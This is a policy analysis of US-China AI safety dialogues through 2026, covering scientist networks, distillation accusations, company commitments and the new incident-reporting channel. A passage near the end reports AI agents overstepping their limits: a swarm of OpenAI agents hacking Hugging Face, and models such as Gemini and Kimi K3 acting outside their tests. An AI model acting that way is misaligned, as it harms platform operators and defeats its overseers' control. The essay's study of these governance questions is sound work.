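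Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. American statements can feed this suspicion. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also argued that it would be very dangerous for the United States and everyone else if China took the lead. Amodei may well believe both things, but a reader in Beijing could easily see the slowdown as part of a plan to keep China behind. Some European biologists suspected a similar motive behind the American pause of 1974.

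In Kimmel's account, American hawks have the opposite worry, that China has an incentive to keep talking while conceding very little. They point to its slow enforcement of earlier promises on hacking and trade. Kimmel considers these fair points but not a reason to give up, and adds that both governments may sometimes want talks that achieve nothing. Such talks can make a government look responsible and delay binding rules.

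Nobody can prove their motives, but Americans who want to be believed in Beijing could support rules that would burden their own country, as the Chinese signatories did in London. For example, they could back limits that would bind the leading American companies first.

Accusations of copying have made such gestures harder to trust. Distillation means asking a strong model a large number of questions and training another model on its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they say the companies broke the terms of use and used resellers to hide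 who they were.

China called the charge "groundless" and has accused the United States of stealing from Chinese models. Some details in the American account are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until that August. This error doesn't refute the general charge, but it gives sceptics grounds to question it.

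The list of companies is awkward for the dialogues because it includes Z.AI, the new name of Zhipu AI, whose head signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. Copying a model's answers does not cross any of those lines, so he may have signed in good faith. But engineers from American laboratories will now hesitate to discuss unpublished safety work with Z.AI's staff.

The remedy could also do some harm. NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A safety researcher in China who puts thousands of test questions to an American model may look much like someone trying to copy it, and could end up publishing results based on altered answers.

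### Are the people who build the systems there?

A few company scientists have signed the International Dialogues' statements, and many more people from industry have taken part in the Singapore meetings. But none of CnAISDA's eight members is a company, although the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory both develop models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the official US-China plans also lacked private-sector involvement.

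This matters because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Company staff know things a professor may not, such as what an unreleased model can do or which safety measures engineers skip when they are short of time. That knowledge also makes their employers hesitant to send them. Guest and Williams point out that a developer may fear its staff will reveal what it has achieved internally.

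Company staff may also have little say over what their employer does, and Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure the other participants understand this. Otherwise, when a company does the opposite of what its scientist recommended, those participants may conclude that the scientist was lying.

### What organisers can do about it

Guest and colleagues based their guidance on Pugwash, Asilomar, a series of workshops on AI ethics with participants from East and West, and handbooks on unofficial diplomacy. They admitted that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

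They recommend putting technical questions on the agenda and spending little time on military uses of AI, since people tend to think of national security as a contest. Guest and Williams suggest discussing safety methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. Chinese advice is similar. Wang Yifan, in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, expected more from subjects like crime and terrorism than from defence.

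The views of former officials only partly support this advice. Those in Kimmel's poll gave just two of the twelve topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was using new models to repair open-source software, and the other was nuclear risk, a military subject on which the two governments had already reached an agreement in 2024. The sample was very small, seven of one diplomat's contacts, but all of them had been through such negotiations.

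The guidance is to invite participants who can look beyond official positions, have good connections at home and hold a range of views about the other country. If all the participants are known to be friendly to China, American critics can dismiss whatever the group agrees on. The published lists of signatories don't show whether organisers have tried to include hawks.

Participants from third countries may stop a meeting from feeling like a contest between two powers, but they can also tilt it toward the American side. Guest and colleagues found that, among the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides China and the United States that was not a clear American ally. They also recommend meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Singapore has hosted such meetings with some success, but the International Dialogues have so far alternated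 between Europe and China.

Of the ways to build trust between researchers, confidentiality has been tried the longest. The usual rule, which Pugwash follows, lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Brookings and Tsinghua also chose to work discreetly, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and their dialogue has run for twelve rounds since 2019.

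It is less clear whether organisers should publish the guest list. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges, which is an argument for secrecy. But Paul Berg thought inviting journalists to Asilomar had made people more willing to accept the conference's conclusions. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the participants who would benefit from being named.

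A good chairperson can ease suspicion about motives. Guest and colleagues retell a story from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of unofficial talks. In one deadlocked meeting, each group thought its own country's politics were messy while the other country's were orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones pointed this out, and the talks got going again. Americans who take every remark by a Chinese professor as Beijing's policy may be making the same mistake.

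No study seems to have compared similar dialogues run in different ways, so it is hard to say which of these practices work. A dialogue may last because of its rules, its funding or the patience of a few people. Guidelines against sharing technical details are the hardest to assess, because if they failed, anyone who had learned something useful would have a strong reason not to reveal it.

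## Have these networks changed what governments and laboratories do?

On 26 September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Scientists from both countries had asked for common rules on reporting incidents two years earlier, in the Venice statement. The scientists may have influenced their governments, or the governments may have ignored them until a series of accidents made the same idea look urgent. To tell which happened, we would need evidence of how the idea reached decision-makers and what they would have done without it. That evidence is easier to find for laboratories, because they publish more than diplomats do.

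### What the Shanghai laboratory borrowed

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI and an assessment that applied it to several Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step for China, where researchers had done little work on dangers such as AI systems engaging in strategic deception or helping people build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so he had little reason to flatter them. He noted that the laboratory had moved closer to American and British evaluators in both the risks it studied and the methods it used.

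The laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's software for testing models. This is the best-documented case of influence in the field, because foreign evaluators had the approach first and the software shows where part of it came from.

These networks may not explain why the Shanghai researchers used Inspect, though. The British institute publishes it, so they could have used it without meeting anyone from Britain. A state-backed laboratory that wants recognition abroad also has reason to use tests that foreigners accept. Concordia AI's role is stronger evidence of the networks' influence, because it is a bridging organisation that helped write the framework itself. But Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so some of this was Chinese experts persuading other Chinese experts.

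The laboratory's demonstrated practice is measurement. Its assessment shows developers how dangerous their models may be, but nobody has to act on it, and AI Frontiers doesn't report that any company delayed or changed a release because of the results. AI Frontiers also considers Chinese evaluation work far less mature than American and British work.

### What Chinese companies promised

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing severe risks. That December, an industry alliance within the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology released commitments that closely mirror the Seoul text. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

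The scientists' dialogues probably deserve only a little credit for this. A government summit produced the text, and a state-affiliated body brought it to Chinese companies. Both steps could have happened even if Chinese and American scientists had never met.

Companies have been slower to keep the commitments than to sign them. When the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing. That autumn, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy outside China. If DeepSeek felt obliged to explain its absence, that would be a sign that the commitments were becoming a norm.

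Nearly all of this borrowing went from West to East. There is little sign of a Western company changing how it tests or releases models because of something Chinese researchers proposed.

### How foreign debates reach Chinese regulators

Matt Sheehan, who studies how China makes its AI rules, describes how international debates about AI can reach Chinese regulators without relying on dialogues. According to AI Frontiers' summary of his research, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow these debates, digest them and feed them into the regulatory process. In Adler and Haas's terms this is diffusion, except that the people who come up with an idea may never meet those who pass it on.

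In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay on the day President Trump arrived in Beijing. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and that managing its risks had become a global issue. The report, chaired by a professor in Montreal, had become part of the Chinese policy debate within about three months of its publication.

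Tracing an idea into an official text is much harder. The best candidate is the call for an "AI safety supervision system" in the July 2024 decision of the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets economic policy for years ahead. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue had the idea earlier, having asked for registration and audits of advanced models since Ditchley, and they had presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials four months before the plenum.

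No public document appears to show who put the phrase into the decision, and the phrase itself is too short to contain any of the scientists' reasoning. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the party may have been thinking of censorship as much as of AI systems that escape control. China was already regulating AI models, and Britain and the United States had recently founded their safety institutes, which gave Beijing another reason to want something similar. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed, and so far it mainly deals with foreigners, although many observers had expected a body that would test models.

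The association's founding document of February 2025 is more closely linked to the dialogues. AI Frontiers quotes it as calling for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Venice statement had proposed early-warning thresholds five months before. The wording is fairly distinctive, and Fu Ying, who signed the Venice statement, became the association's main public champion. However, the founding document is not binding on anyone. The party's decision carries great authority but only loosely resembles anything the scientists wrote.

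### The official talks before 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the meeting as a matter of security and technology, while the Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry department that handles North America, treated it largely as a way to steady relations. The Americans complained about misuse of AI and the Chinese about restrictions on chips, and there was no joint statement.

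That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. Jake Sullivan had been Biden's national security adviser, so he was describing his own government's work.

During the transition to the Trump administration, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, quotes him as saying they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The U.S. and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

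### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave access only to selected partners. The Los Angeles Times reported that before Trump's visit to Beijing, shared alarm about Mythos had led American and Chinese officials to quietly explore reviving talks on an emergency channel.

Trump and Xi met there between 13 and 15 May. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would deal with keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less committed. In an interview quoted by Geopolitechs, he found it hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

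Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. In early September, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported an American proposal that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the discussion did not cover chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

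Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced that they had established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* on 25 September, at most a day before the announcement, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published only a few sentences about the dialogue and the channel, in its summary of the summit. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

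The agenda became more technical in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi himself spoke more generally in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), saying the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

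If Bessent's account is right, the leaders have extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. But the governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November, and by 5 December there was no public account of whether it had taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that there is also no public information on who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert.

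A formal channel may not help in a crisis. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line built for such occasions, but Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, and that agreed contacts and incident categories could help them establish the facts early.

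### Did unofficial dialogues prepare these talks?

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua with helping to lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva meeting. But Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre and has spent seven years in that dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the delegations arrived expecting different agendas because diplomats hadn't prepared properly. If both accounts are right, the experts may have helped persuade their governments to meet but had little effect on the meeting itself.

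That month, American and Chinese experts with close government ties also met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes their exchange as well planned and more detailed than the official one. The unofficial talks seem to have done little to improve the official ones.

The best case for influence in 2026 is the incident channel, an idea experts had early. Besides the Venice statement, there is Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), in which a participant in unofficial talks wrote that American experts wanted early-warning systems, incident reporting and ways to share information across borders. Chinese experts publicly proposed much the same. According to AI Safety China, Xiao Qian, who represents Tsinghua in the dialogue with Brookings, called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents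 on 12 May, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University did so two days later. The American government made its formal proposal four months after that.

The articles by Xiao and Cai can't have been the source, however, because the Los Angeles Times had already reported on 11 May that officials were exploring an emergency channel. The idea could have come from earlier private conversations, but nobody has shown how it got from them to Bessent or He. Fudan University, citing Reuters, notes that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI agenda, mainly because they already had a working relationship. The unofficial dialogues, by contrast, mostly bring together scientists and specialists in foreign policy and defence.

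There was at least one opportunity to pass on ideas in the four weeks before the New York meeting. On 25 August, Chinese officials and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere in Beijing, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The timing would be stronger evidence of influence if a participant had described what happened to the ideas afterwards.

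Such accounts may never appear. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the dialogue with Tsinghua, told Brookings that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability makes the talks useful to officials, but it also removes the evidence a historian would want. Edelman said that unofficial dialogues never have more access than official ones but can hopefully contribute better ideas.

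The announced policy contains little that only an expert would have written. The IAPS think-tank proposal *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes routine information sharing, notification procedures, a review after each incident, and subgroups with technical officials and people from industry. The governments' statements contain none of this detail, and nothing like the Montreal Protocol's weights for each chemical. Officials also didn't need a computer scientist to suggest a hotline, since it is a familiar diplomatic tool with a famous Cold War precedent.

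The leaders also did not follow the experts on nuclear weapons. In May, Sun Chenghao proposed bringing other nuclear powers into the 2024 agreement and working out more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. According to Bessent, in Shenzhen Trump and Xi instead applied the agreement's principle to other military operations.

Events explain when official talks resumed much better than advice does. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout the two-year freeze in official talks, so their existence can't explain why it ended in 2026. Sullivan's experience is close to a test of this, because the Trump administration wasn't interested when it heard the advice to keep talking at the start of 2025, but changed its position within weeks of Mythos.

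Incidents over the summer added to the pressure. Lim and Kok recount that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists other models that had acted outside the limits of their tests, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3. Officials in both capitals could therefore see that their own companies' systems might cause an incident.

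Leaders had other reasons to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued that talks would give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Trump and Xi also planned to meet four times in one year, so they regularly needed things to announce.

But a crisis doesn't rule out expert influence, as the ozone case showed. Edelman said he had heard from Beijing that technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up, which is the uncertainty that Haas's mechanism requires. Mythos can explain why the governments started talking in 2026, but it explains less well why they chose particular subjects.

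One of those subjects, non-state actors, was the focus of the London statement, which scientists at the International Dialogues drafted between 17 and 19 April. On 24 April an American Treasury official said that the leaders would discuss AI safety and non-state actors, according to Geopolitechs. The statement is unlikely to have shaped the leaders' agenda within five days, and the scientists and officials were probably both reacting to Mythos.

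Testing models before release is a better candidate for expert influence. On 13 May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Six months later Bessent put testing on the agenda. But by then Washington had set up its own nominally voluntary system for reviewing models before release, so the idea may have come from inside the government.

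### Two explanations: Kalish and Li

Kalish (2025) applies Haas's theory to the AI safety movement in the thesis *Existential Risk* to explain why the movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish finds that the movement had many features of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition pushed it aside. In the United States, early interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political division and pressure to deregulate. In China, the state supported ethical principles and included experts in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

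The following year, 2025, fits this argument even better than the years Kalish studied. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the American government declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit and dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. In March it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, which may be why nobody from the academy signed the Shanghai statement four months later. No public evidence links the two, but a listing like this makes contact riskier for both sides.

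The events of 2026 fit Kalish's argument less well. The rivalry had not eased when the leaders met in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. American politicians also had doubts about cooperation. Semafor quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought an AI channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property, and reports that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel anyway, so rivalry alone can't have decided the outcome.

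Kalish could reply, consistently with the evidence, that the governments acted out of self-interest and that the scientists were as marginal as before. That reply would be wrong if either government had given up an advantage on scientists' advice, but neither did in 2026. Telling a rival about an accident and keeping humans involved in major military decisions required very little sacrifice. Trump continued to reject a slowdown in developing frontier models, which would require a large one.

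Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus separates policy cooperation between the United States and China, which collapsed in 2025, from research cooperation, which survived and by Li's account intensified. Climate cooperation between the two countries depended on political sponsors and shrank when they left office, whereas the AI dialogues never relied on them. Li adds that both countries face the same technical risks and that many people in the field have worked together before. But Li worries that the results rarely reach policymakers. The glossary from Brookings and Tsinghua, for example, has no formal route into the American agency that writes technical standards.

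Research cooperation has intensified only through dialogues and joint reports, since joint papers in AI as a whole seem to have peaked in 2019. Li also wrote that no bilateral framework for AI had followed the leaders' 2025 truce and that none might emerge under this administration, but the two governments announced a thin one in September.

Li's main point has held up well. In September 2026, Kimmel, a former diplomat, advised the two governments to ask AI safety experts for their knowledge and "get closer to the margins" of the unofficial dialogues. Concordia AI counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West. Kimmel would hardly need to give this advice if officials were already relying on them. Kimmel's poll also found that people from the unofficial talks and the safety field were more optimistic than former officials about nearly every topic, which suggests the two groups had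 not discussed their views with each other much.

One exception came in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. At least one member of Congress has therefore heard from Chinese experts directly, but Sanders has little influence over the Trump administration. The gap is probably narrower in China, where Xue advises the cabinet, but outsiders can't see what the cabinet does with the advice.

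Li and Kalish disagree about what would help. If Li is right, researchers need better connections to government, such as people who carry results from the dialogues to the bodies that write standards in each country. If Kalish is right, better connections would achieve little as long as the advice conflicts with the race for technological dominance. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Li's remedy could work for technical subjects like testing and incident reports, but that Kalish's obstacle remains for any measure that would slow a country's AI development.

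The promised exchange on testing should provide more evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate models and authority over security and diplomacy. Both governments may have to bring in outsiders, and researchers who already know one another from the dialogues would be obvious choices. If the governments name these researchers to the delegations, or adopt a test the researchers wrote, it will be much easier to show how scientists influenced the talks.
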